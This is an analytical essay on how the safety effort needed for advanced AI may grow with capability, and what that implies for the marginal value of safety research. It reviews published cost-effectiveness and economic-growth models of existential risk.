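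Real beliefs don't have such sharp edges, and f is never perfectly flat. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa asks only that f change by no more than about a factor of 1.5 per doubling over most of the distribution. That standard is reasonable for comparing small changes in effort but too loose for comparing forms. At C = 10, raising κ by 1 moves the adjusted effort by 3.3 doublings, so a factor of 1.5 per doubling could make the marginal values differ by a factor of 3.8. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, similarly cautions that the results of such models depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

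### An example with a bell curve

In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt asked what would change if difficulty, D, followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that ln D follows a bell curve. Suppose the median difficulty is 100 units at C = 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so D has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10 and 1,000. Suppose also that capability has since risen to C = 10. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

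When S = 300 and κ = 1, the adjusted effort is 30, which is 0.52 factors of ten below the median. A bell curve has 30% of its probability below that point, and its density there is 0.348 per factor of ten, or 0.151 per unit of ln D. Dividing by 300 gives 0.00050, so one more unit adds 0.050 percentage points. The table gives the results for all three forms at two levels of effort.

| Safety effort (S) | κ | Median requirement at C = 10 | Chance of success | Next unit adds |
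|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 68% | 0.052 points |
| 300 | 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 0.050 points |
| 300 | 2 | 10,000 | 6% | 0.018 points |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100 | 93% | 0.0019 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 68% | 0.0052 points |
| 3,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 30% | 0.0050 points |

One more unit of research is worth least under κ = 2 if people have already done 300 units, but it is worth least under the fixed threshold if they have done 3,000. The order reverses because another unit is most likely to be decisive when the effort so far is close to the requirement. If κ = 2, 300 units are so far short of the median requirement that one more is unlikely to close the gap. Under the fixed threshold, 3,000 units are 30 times the median requirement, so another is probably unnecessary. It is more likely to be useful if the requirement has grown tenfold or a hundredfold.

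If safety gets harder as AI gets more capable, success is less likely at every level of effort. But the next unit of research becomes less valuable where effort is far behind and more valuable where effort would otherwise be ample, so the added difficulty is not by itself an argument for or against funding more research.

For a given S, the marginal value is highest under the κ that makes the odds of success even. At C = 10, that κ is about 0.48 with 300 units and 1.48 with 3,000. Two forms give the same marginal value when S equals 100 × C^m, where m is the average of their exponents. At C = 10, the fixed and proportional requirements therefore tie at 316 units, and the fixed requirement ties with κ = 2 at 1,000.

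In the example, an extra unit is worth more than the one before it only while the chance of success is below about 1%. Above that, returns diminish under every form.

Multiplying the value of one unit by the size of a grant becomes less accurate as the grant gets larger. Starting from 300, a programme of 100 units adds 4.3 points under the fixed threshold, 4.5 under the proportional requirement and 1.7 if κ = 2. Multiplying the marginal values by 100 would give 5.2, 5.0 and 1.8, which puts the first two in the wrong order. For a large programme, subtracting the chance of success without it from the chance with it is more accurate.

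The assumed form matters when a funder is choosing between safety research and something else, such as malaria nets. It doesn't affect the choice between two safety projects that add to the same total, because it changes the value of both by the same factor.

### How far capability has moved

At C = 10, the choice of form changes the marginal value by less than a factor of three, but the gap grows quickly with capability. If C reaches 100 while S stays at 300, the next unit of research still adds 0.052 points under the fixed threshold, but 0.018 under the proportional requirement and 0.00012 if κ = 2. The highest value is then more than 400 times the lowest.

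These comparisons depend on the capability level at which the forms are assumed to agree, which in the example is C = 1. Suppose people had instead estimated the requirement at C = 10, and put its median at 1,000 units whatever the form. Then with 300 units of effort, all three forms would give a 30% chance of success and a marginal value of 0.050 points at C = 10, and they would disagree only about other levels of capability.

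So κ = 2 means little until the analyst states the capability level at which D was estimated. For AI, the natural choice is the level of current systems, because we have at least some evidence about them. The form then affects the value of research through how much capability grows between now and when the safety work has to hold.

### A jump in the requirement

If the requirement rises in steps, the same formula works with a step function g(C) in place of C^κ. The unknown D multiplies g(C), and the marginal value becomes f(ln(S/g(C)))/S. Suppose g is 1 until C reaches 10 and then jumps to 10. The table's figures for κ = 0 apply just before the jump, and those for κ = 1 apply just after it.

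In a field with 300 units, the chance of success would drop from 68% to 30%, but the value of the next unit would hardly change. In a field with 3,000 units, the chance would drop less, from 93% to 68%, and the next unit would become 2.7 times as valuable. If researchers in the larger field thought C = 10 was equally likely to be before or after the jump, they should value the next unit at the average of its values in the two cases, about 0.0035 percentage points.

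This assumes that all the earlier work still counts. If only half of the 3,000 units carry over, the useful total is 1,500 and the chance of success falls to 57%. But one more unit of work on the new problem then adds 0.011 points to that chance, nearly six times as much as a unit did just before the jump, because it is a larger share of the useful total. Another unit of the old kind of work adds half as much if half of it also carries over.

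### How much uncertainty about D is reasonable?

The width of the distribution matters as much as the form. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) shows that under the log-uniform model, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the width of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. It recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own effort probably won't decide the outcome but working on the problem anyway, because a small chance of deciding it is worth a lot.

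The inverse relation holds only while the field is inside the range. Under a bell curve, narrowing the uncertainty raises the value of work near the median requirement and lowers the value of work far from it. The table shows the same example with a standard deviation of a factor of three instead of ten.

| Safety effort (S) | κ | Chance of success | Next unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 84% | 0.073 points |
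| 300 | 1 | 14% | 0.066 points |
| 300 | 2 | 0.07% | 0.0007 points |
| 3,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.0001 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 84% | 0.0073 points |
| 3,000 | 2 | 14% | 0.0066 points |

With 300 units, the next one is now about 100 times as valuable under the fixed threshold as it is if κ = 2, up from about three times. In general, halving the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale raises the ratio of the next unit's values under two forms to its fourth power, so a ratio of 3 becomes 81. Someone who is confident about D therefore has much more reason to determine κ.

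Wide uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment seems justified. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to quantify a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible. It uses rough estimates made by AI models, which put the labour needed to make steam engines safe at about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and the labour spent on rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million. If someone thought there was a two-thirds chance that alignment lay between those two, the standard deviation would be a factor of about 13, slightly wider than the factor of ten in the first example.

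The same post includes a guess that the field may be 10 to 20% done. Estimates of past work run from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, partly because the AI models differed on whom to count, so the total requirement could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. That range would be much narrower if the amount of past work were known. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) allows for a larger total. Hubinger thinks that alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and that people haven't seen much evidence against this.

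One could also ask for the chance of success at two levels of effort instead of asking about D. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the most favourable of five scenarios and 75% in the least favourable, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Moving from a 25% to a 93% chance of success takes 2.15 standard deviations of a bell curve. If the best scenario involved 140 times as much adjusted effort as the worst, the standard deviation would be a factor of ten; if it involved only ten times as much, the factor would be about 2.9. This is a rough check at best, since the scenarios also differ in institutional support and in how people use their effort.

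### Averaging over forms

An analyst who isn't sure about κ could be tempted to use its average value. The correct method is to calculate the marginal value for each form and average the results, weighting each by its probability:

Marginal value = the sum of pᵢ × fᵢ(ln(S/C^κᵢ)) / S

where pᵢ is the probability of form i and fᵢ is the density of ln D if that form is correct.

Suppose κ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. In the first example, with 300 units at C = 10, the average marginal value is 0.040 points. Using the average exponent of 1 instead gives 0.050, about a quarter too high. At C = 1,000, the correct average is 0.018 points but the average exponent gives only 0.0024, a much larger error in the other direction. Nearly all of the 0.018 comes from the possibility that κ is 0. More research is therefore still valuable even if the field would be hopelessly behind under the other two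 values of κ, because the requirement may not have grown at all.

The same problem arises with any input that has a nonlinear effect on the result. Cotton-Barratt notes that when returns are logarithmic and the field's future size, S, is uncertain, one should average 1/S rather than S. If the field's total effort will be either 1,000 or 10,000 units with equal probability, the average of 1/S is 0.00055, but one divided by the average of S is 0.00018. Using the average size would make extra work look about a third as valuable as it is.

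If κ can take any value and has its own bell curve, the calculation is simpler. The logarithm of the requirement is ln D + κ × ln C, and if D and κ are independent, this also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation

√(σ² + (τ × ln C)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of ln D and τ is that of κ. With σ equal to a factor of ten and τ = 0.5, the overall standard deviation is a factor of 13 at C = 10 and more than 60 at C = 1,000. Uncertainty about the form therefore acts as extra uncertainty about the size of the requirement, and it grows as capability moves away from the level at which people estimated D.

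D and κ may well not be independent. Someone who expects human oversight to fail for stronger systems may think that the problem is easy now but will quickly get harder, which means a small D and a large κ. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows how multiplying the averages of linked quantities can mislead. In its example, a coin toss decides whether a box contains a puzzle that pays $1,000 and is almost impossible to solve in an hour, or one that pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250, but it is worth less than $1. An analyst can avoid this mistake by choosing a separate distribution of D for each form, which the formula allows.

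### What an analyst should report

Readers can check an estimate of what safety research is worth, and redo it with their own beliefs, only if they know:

- how much safety effort everyone will have made by the time the work has to hold, and what counts towards that total
- how capable AI will be by then, in stated units
- the median and spread of D, and the level of capability at which they apply
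- which forms the analyst considered, and the probability of each
- how much earlier work still counts after a jump
- the probability that no amount of effort would be enough
- the level of risk that counts as success

The first item is easy to get wrong. *ITN 201* describes estimates that include an area's broad benefits but only a narrow set of the people working on it, which makes the area look more neglected than it is. For example, an analyst who includes secure data centres in the definition of success should also include security engineers in S.

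*ITN 201* also advises against testing an estimate by varying its inputs at random. It is better to ask which inputs would change together under a particular view of the world. An optimist might think that the median of D is 100, κ is 0.5 and all 3,000 units of past work are relevant. At C = 10, this gives an 84% chance of success, and one more unit adds 0.0036 points. A pessimist might think that the median is 1,000, κ is 2 and only a tenth of past work and of any new unit is relevant.

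Replacing any one of the optimist's three beliefs with the pessimist's raises the value of the next unit of research to between 0.0050 and 0.0058 points. Replacing all three cuts the chance of success to 0.6% and the value of the next unit to 0.00024 points, a fifteenth of the optimist's figure. An analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would see only the increases and might wrongly conclude that pessimism always strengthens the case for research.

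## Which form do published cost-effectiveness models use?

Hardly any published estimate of the value of AI safety work reports all of those inputs. The ten models discussed here are meant to help donors choose grants, students choose careers or governments set budgets, and none takes κ as an input from the user. But every model that estimates risk has to convert effort into lower risk somehow, and that step often implicitly determines the form of the requirement.

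### Asking what a doubling would do

The Global Priorities Project put a calculator online, based on a method of Cotton-Barratt's, for the probability that one person's career in AI safety research averts an existential catastrophe. The user enters three numbers:

- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, given all the safety work that people will do
- the share of the bad outcomes that a safety community twice as large would avert
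- the size of the community by the time the risky systems arrive

The calculator multiplies the risk by the share and divides by the size of the community. With a risk of 10%, a share of 10% and a community of 1,000, one more career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

Dividing the value of a doubling by the community's size gives the average value per person added. If returns are logarithmic, the first person added is worth 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times that average. The error from using the average is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and the calculator's makers expected its answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

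Jordan Taylor built a spreadsheet for the same career decision in 2022. It first divided the community's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so the next researcher is worth less than the average one. Taylor added a correction that makes each additional researcher worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The user sets the percentage by estimating what a community half the size would achieve.

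If half the community would achieve 75% of the benefit, the next researcher adds 27% as much benefit as the average one. Returns then diminish much faster than logarithmically. If the community grew tenfold at the same rate of decay, the next researcher's value would fall by a factor of almost 400 million, compared with a factor of 10 under logarithmic returns. This model is mathematically equivalent to a fixed threshold whose difficulty D follows an exponential distribution. Someone who answers 75% is therefore also assuming that, if research can avert the disaster at all, a third of the current community would probably be enough.

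The commenter had instead suggested that each doubling of cumulative effort cuts risk by a relative 5 to 10%. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, adopted this rule with a default of 5%. In Hazem's calculator, the field's total is about 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years, and a student who graduates in 2029 and works until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives around 2033 adds 1.7. At the default risk of 0.75%, this lowers the risk by about 6 in 100 million. Hazem then allows for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job and counts 90 billion present and future people. On these assumptions, the career is equivalent to donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

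In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate of the risk was 25%, not the 0.75% Hazem had attributed to it. The correct figure would raise the result 33-fold. Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Hazem was least confident in the 5%, which nobody has measured.

If each doubling of research cuts risk by the same fraction, risk is proportional to S^(−α), where S is the amount of research. This matches the Pareto model of difficulty. With a 5% cut per doubling, α is 0.074, and halving the risk would take about 12,000 times as much research.

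The fixed requirement is easiest to see in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its main version assumes that an "ideal" workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns up to that size. With about 350 people in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms. A linear version gives 10. A third version divides the existing field's effect very unequally among its members and gives an average of 286, but that average is for people already in the field, and the next person to join would probably add less.

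The ideal size doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. If the ideal size were 10 million, the main version would give 35 microdooms instead of 49. The drop is small because the ideal size appears only inside a logarithm.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses averages throughout. In its median case, five years of research have a 50% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 5%, and the paper divides the benefit equally among 2,500 researchers. That comes to one life saved for every five minutes of work. The pessimistic case gives one life saved per year of work. Neither case includes diminishing returns, so one more researcher would probably add less than these figures suggest.

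### A budget for the whole field

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, with about 40 inputs. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety, initially $4 billion, and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. The rest earns a return. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, whenever it arrives.

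Research builds up a stock, K, which changes each year by

x^0.3 − 0.03 × K

where x is that year's research spending. Doubling the spending therefore produces only 23% more new research, and 3% of the stock becomes useless each year. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that 1 to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. That range implies depreciation of roughly 4 to 16% a year, so the model's 3% is somewhat optimistic.

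Research and influence together determine preparedness, P. The user chooses how far one can substitute for the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives is then

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (P − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance is 50%, and l controls how steeply the chance rises around that point. The main formula in Cook and Corlouer's post omits the reciprocal, which would make every probability greater than 1, but a simplified version elsewhere in the post includes it.

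S₀ never changes, so this is a fixed threshold with a gradual transition. Capability enters only through the date AGI arrives, for which the user supplies probabilities. Depreciation partly makes up for this because it has some of the effect of a rising requirement, although it depends on time and not on C. The price of influence also partly makes up for it, rising as the AI industry grows and eventually reaching 50 times its 2015 level.

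Cook and Corlouer list the assumption that safety research and AI capabilities are independent among the model's limitations, but don't expect it to have a large effect. With their own exponent of 0.3, it could, because doubling the research done in a given time takes about ten times the money (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10). If growing capability doubled the research needed before AGI arrived, the funder would need roughly ten times the research budget.

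The model's measure of success is the chance of success discounted by 2% a year, so the undiscounted probabilities would be higher. The measure is 0.317 at the baseline budget, 0.668 at ten times that budget, and 0.092 at a tenth of it. Between half and ten times the baseline budget, each doubling adds about 0.10 to 0.12. Over that range the model behaves much like one with log-uniform difficulty, even though its equations are quite different.

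The table shows the best average rate of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money per year. The hard cases appear as ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different places. A problem counts as easy if AGI arriving immediately would have a 25% chance of going well, medium if the chance is 10%, and hard if it is 4%.

| Difficulty | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
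|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem therefore raises the best spending rate if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is far off. If AGI is near, the funder may never use the money it saves. If AGI is far off and the problem is hard, early spending barely changes the chance of success, and saving lets the fund grow until it can buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve.

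Actual spending at the time was at most 3% a year. The best schedule did 39% better than spending 4% a year for a problem of medium difficulty with AGI expected around 2030, but less than 2% better in the hard case with AGI around 2050. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. Cook reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each" input, and sometimes no more, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the percentages.

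Every cell in the table uses a fixed S₀, so a funder who expects AGI around 2050 has twenty more years to reach the same target than one who expects it around 2030. This is reasonable if AGI is a set level of ability that always needs the same safeguards. But if a later AGI would result from far more capability effort, and the safety requirement grows with that effort, the model overstates the safety of a late arrival.

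### How much should a whole society spend?

The economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a single existential risk comes due after ten years. Its size is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−a × s)

Here s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk each year, δ₀ is the risk if it spends nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and a measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that, at the baseline value of a, spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

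Society should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption it gives up is worth as much as the lives that dollar can be expected to save. This gives the condition

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With deliberately low values for the other two, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which means spending almost 1.8% of GDP.

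The full solution for the baseline is much higher, 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, mainly because η is 0.275 in the baseline. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the solution falls to 8.3%. These figures do not count future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline solution to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

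Society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

approximately. ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the risk comes due, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. Making ξ five times smaller would reduce the product to 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. In 10 million simulations with random inputs, the average best budget was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations gave zero.

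In Jones's model, risk depends only on spending. AI can make people richer, but greater capability does not make it more dangerous or more expensive to make safe. As with Taylor's correction, the formula describes a fixed threshold with exponentially distributed difficulty, applied to the part of the risk that spending can remove.

If the requirement doubles, each dollar becomes half as effective. Halving *a* in Jones's equation to reflect this lowers the best budget from 15.8% to 13.3% of GDP. If the requirement quadruples, as it would after one doubling of capability when κ = 2, the best budget falls to 1.5%. If it rises fivefold, the best budget is zero.

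This calculation leaves the initial risk at 1%. If both the requirement and the initial risk double, the best budget rises to about 25% of GDP. Including capability in the model could therefore make the best budget much higher or much lower, so the baseline can't be treated as a cautious estimate in either direction.

### Counting research, or cutting risk by a percentage

Models from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measure a programme's benefit by the number of quality-adjusted research years it adds, and do not estimate risk. Each year of work is weighted by the kind of researcher, the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. By this measure, a university student group produced 140 quality-adjusted years per million dollars, and a social event at a machine learning conference produced 29,000.

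This measures S, so it is compatible with any form of requirement. The Center chose it because estimating the effect on existential risk would need strong assumptions about how research changes outcomes. But the Center still has to compare research done at different times, and it counts research next year as 20% less valuable than research today, mainly because early work can make a young field grow faster. At that rate, a research year now is worth six that begin in eight years. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because better models will be available to study, a research year now is worth only 0.23 of one that begins in eight years. People who expect a jump in capability to make today's methods obsolete have reason to prefer the second assumption.

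Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model in 2023 that compares charities across causes. For work on existential risk, the user enters a percentage cut in yearly risk that lasts a few decades, and the probabilities that the project has no effect or does harm. According to a comment on Hazem's post, the defaults for a small project on AI misalignment are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it is harmful. Rethink Priorities advises users not to rely heavily on any of the defaults.

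Users can enter different yearly risks for different periods, so they can model AI becoming more dangerous over time. But the percentage by which a project cuts that risk is a separate input, and the model draws its inputs independently. If more capable AI requires more safety effort, growth in capability changes both the risk and how much a given project reduces it, so the two inputs should be correlated. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that omitting correlations like this could reverse the model's conclusions.

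The chance of harm in the Rethink Priorities model covers the possibility that safety work also speeds up AI development, which most of the other models omit. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did this by making AI easier to commercialise. A project that raises both S and C lowers risk only if the percentage increase in S is more than κ times the percentage increase in C. Users of the model have to account for that comparison in a single probability.

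A newer model supports the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May to divide donations among charitable funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model allocates money in $2 million steps, and each fund becomes less cost-effective as it receives more. The user can also give each fund a multiplier for how advanced AI might change its cost-effectiveness, other than by causing extinction.

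Of the ten models, this one comes closest to accounting for capability. But a donor who expects safety to get harder would still have to work out whether to set the multiplier above or below 1, which depends on how much safety work people have already done.

### Does it matter that capability is missing?

Four of the ten models fix the requirement in their equations, and none makes it a function of capability. Someone can build such a model without believing that κ is 0, because an estimate for a single moment, such as the arrival of AGI, uses one number for the requirement and doesn't need κ. A correct estimate of what doubling the safety field would achieve at that moment already accounts for how capable AI will be.

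Inputs of this kind are also easier to estimate. The Global Priorities Project defended its calculator's questions as more approachable than a direct guess at the final probability. One reader replied that the calculator had only replaced one confusing question with two others, but later agreed that the framework helped. A question about κ would probably confuse people more, since few have any intuition about exponents. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends estimating intermediate outputs, and gives only a "maybe" to estimating reductions in existential risk directly.

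The defence is convincing for a single grant and a single date, but it fails when someone reuses an answer for a different date. In Hazem's calculator, a user can move AGI from 2033 to 2040 and leave the risk unchanged. Hazem cites growth of 21% a year in the number of technical safety researchers. If total safety effort grows at that rate, it will be 3.8 times as large after seven more years, so a user who leaves the risk unchanged has assumed, without being asked about it, that the requirement also grows 3.8-fold.

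A similar problem arises when people compare safety research with slowing AI down. "Risk averted by a doubling" says nothing about κ on its own, but it implies a value once the user also has a view about how capability affects risk. In the Pareto model behind Hazem's 5%, risk is proportional to

S^(−α) × C^(κ × α)

Under a proportional requirement, doubling capability must then raise the risk by 5.3%, just enough to cancel the effect of doubling safety research. A tenfold rise in capability would raise it by only 19%. A sceptic who thinks safety research achieves very little must therefore also think that capability growth does little harm, unless κ is well above 1. If the sceptic thinks doubling capability with no further safety work would raise the risk by 20%, the implied κ is about 3.6.

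A calculator that has users estimate how much risk would fall if safety effort doubled could be improved by also having them estimate how much risk would rise if capability doubled. The second question is no harder to understand than the first, and in this model κ is the ratio of the two answers on a logarithmic scale. The answers would still be guesses, but users could check whether they are consistent with each other.

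The models also tend to stop when AGI arrives. Hazem's reason is that AI will then either solve humanity's remaining problems or cause a catastrophe. If the required safety effort keeps rising as systems become more capable, more safety work will be needed after AGI, and stopping there assumes that AI systems will do it successfully.

| Model | How effort lowers risk | Where capability enters | Form of the requirement |
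|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project's calculator | Doubling the field averts a share of bad outcomes | Only through the user's answers | Unstated; any form fits if the answers are for the right date |
| Taylor | Each researcher achieves a constant percentage less than the last | Chance and timing of AGI | Fixed threshold |
| Hazem | Each doubling of research cuts risk by 5% | Date of AGI | Unstated; depends on how the user changes the risk with the date |
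| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | Logarithmic returns up to an ideal workforce, in the main version | Nowhere | Fixed threshold |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | The field's total effect, divided by the number of researchers | Nowhere | Unstated |
| Cook and Corlouer | Spending builds preparedness, which raises success along an S-curve | Date of AGI and the price of influence | Fixed threshold, openly |
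| Center for AI Safety | Not estimated | Nowhere | None |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A percentage cut in yearly risk | Yearly risks that the user can vary by period | Unstated; the cut is independent of the risk |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Estimated effects of each fund, with diminishing returns | A multiplier for each fund | Unstated; depends on the user's multiplier |
| Jones | Removable risk falls exponentially with spending | Income only | Fixed threshold, openly |

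## What do models of economic growth and catastrophe assume?

Economists who study long-run growth have built models that come close to making the safety requirement depend on capability, which none of those ten models does. A richer society can develop more dangerous technology, but it can also afford more protection, so growth could make catastrophe more or less likely.

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put both effects into one equation, in a draft that became a working paper of the same title (2020). Suppose a society consumes Y in total and produces H in safety goods, which include pollution control, laboratory protection and treaties against nuclear proliferation. (Aschenbrenner writes consumption as C.) The hazard rate is then

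δ = δ̄ × Y^ε × H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by ε percent, and a 1% rise in safety lowers it by β percent. To hold the hazard rate at δ, society needs

H = (δ̄/δ)^(1/β) × Y^(ε/β)

If consumption stands in for capability, κ is ε/β. Aschenbrenner's illustration uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, which gives κ ≈ 1.33, so doubling consumption requires about 2.5 times as much safety.

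If society falls behind, the hazard rate grows at a speed that depends on ε − β, not on κ. With those values, if consumption and safety both grow by 2% a year, the hazard rate rises by only 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to double. With ε = 4 and β = 3, κ is the same but the hazard rate doubles every 35 years.

### Low, middling and high exponents

Aschenbrenner points out that earlier economic models of catastrophe implicitly assumed κ = 1. They had a fixed set of possible catastrophes, each of which society could avert with a constant tax on consumption.

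If a society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption and safety grow at the same rate in the long run. The hazard rate then falls towards zero if κ is below 1, rises without limit if κ is above 1, and stays constant if κ is exactly 1. Even a constant hazard rate is eventually fatal. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005%. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, a society needs more safety than it takes to hold the hazard rate steady.

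The society could instead change its shares as it grows. Aschenbrenner assumes that a planner chooses them, one who discounts the future and has no special concern for humanity's long-run survival. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, this planner moves workers and scientists into safety, and the hazard rate eventually falls even if κ is somewhat above 1.

There is a limit, though. Let q be the long-run percentage growth in output per person for each percent of population growth. If living standards stay constant, total consumption grows as fast as the population, at rate n, and the safety requirement grows at κ × n. Even with nearly everyone working on safety, its output can grow at only (1 + q) × n. The hazard rate can therefore fall only if

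κ < 1 + q

Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for q of 0.5 to 2, which puts the limit on κ between 1.5 and 3.

| κ | Constant share for safety | Planner who adjusts the share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Hazard falls to zero; long-run survival is possible | The same |
| Between 1 and 1 + q | Hazard rises without limit; catastrophe is certain | Hazard eventually falls to zero if extra consumption loses value quickly enough |
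| Above 1 + q | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

In the middle row, survival requires giving up most of the growth in consumption per person. With κ = 1.33, q = 1 and a population growing at 1% a year, safety output eventually grows at 2% a year, faster than the requirement, which grows at 1.6%. Total consumption grows at 1.2%, so consumption per person grows by only about 0.2% a year, less than a quarter of the rate possible with fixed shares. The fraction of people who produce anything but safety shrinks towards zero.

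Aschenbrenner thinks κ is probably above 1, because technological risk has arguably risen manyfold over the past century while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen too. The two shouldn't rise together if κ is below 1. But Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and the history also fits a sudden jump in risk. Nuclear weapons arrived within a few years, and a power law fitted to the period before and after would have a steep exponent because of that jump.

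### Why richer societies buy more safety

The planner moves into safety for a reason given in Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), which concerns deaths of individuals rather than of civilisation. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their wellbeing, but an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable. They therefore want to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

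Let γ be the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. In Aschenbrenner's version of the model, if γ = 1.5 and a year of life is currently worth four years' consumption, then after consumption has grown by a factor of c it is worth

6 × √c − 2

years' consumption. If consumption quadruples, a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of four. Since each year's consumption is also four times as large, people would pay ten times as much money for it. If γ is below 1, the ratio can't rise above 1/(1 − γ), so willingness to pay eventually stops outgrowing income. Studies of asset prices and labour supply mostly suggest that γ is above 1.

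*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists signs of such a "pivot to safety" in rich countries. Jones found that health accounts for a growing share of research and total spending. The cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has also risen sharply in the United States since 1970. This evidence is only correlational. Most medical spending also protects the patient, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it. Rising health budgets are therefore weak evidence that societies will buy enough protection against extinction.

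The pivot also doesn't change κ. Aschenbrenner's model has one curve for the safety a society needs and another for the safety it chooses to buy. The hazard rate falls when the safety it buys rises faster than the safety it needs.

### State risk and transition risk

A forum post, *Summary: High risk, low reward*, reports the objection that the worst risks probably come from new technology rather than from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use technology instead. Let A be the most a society could consume with its current technology, and x the fraction it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky production. The hazard rate is

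δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where β now measures how strongly risk responds to x, and is larger than α. Holding the hazard rate constant means reducing x in proportion to A^(−α/β).

In the simulation, α = 1 and β = 2. If society gives up nothing when A = 1, it must give up 90 units and keep 10 when A = 100, and give up 9,900 and keep 100 when A = 10,000. From A = 100 to A = 10,000, technology rises 100-fold and the sacrifice rises 110-fold, so κ is close to 1. Consumption rises only tenfold, so κ measured against consumption is about 2.

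This equation describes state risk, the danger of being at a given level of technology. For example, each year with nuclear arsenals carries some risk. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level, for instance by running an experiment that might go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014.

If all risk is state risk, faster progress is safer under fairly weak conditions. Suppose technology has to pass through a dangerous range with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18% if that takes 100 years and 9.5% if it takes 50. Stopping inside the range makes catastrophe eventually certain. But faster progress can't help if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, because survival is then impossible at any constant rate of growth.

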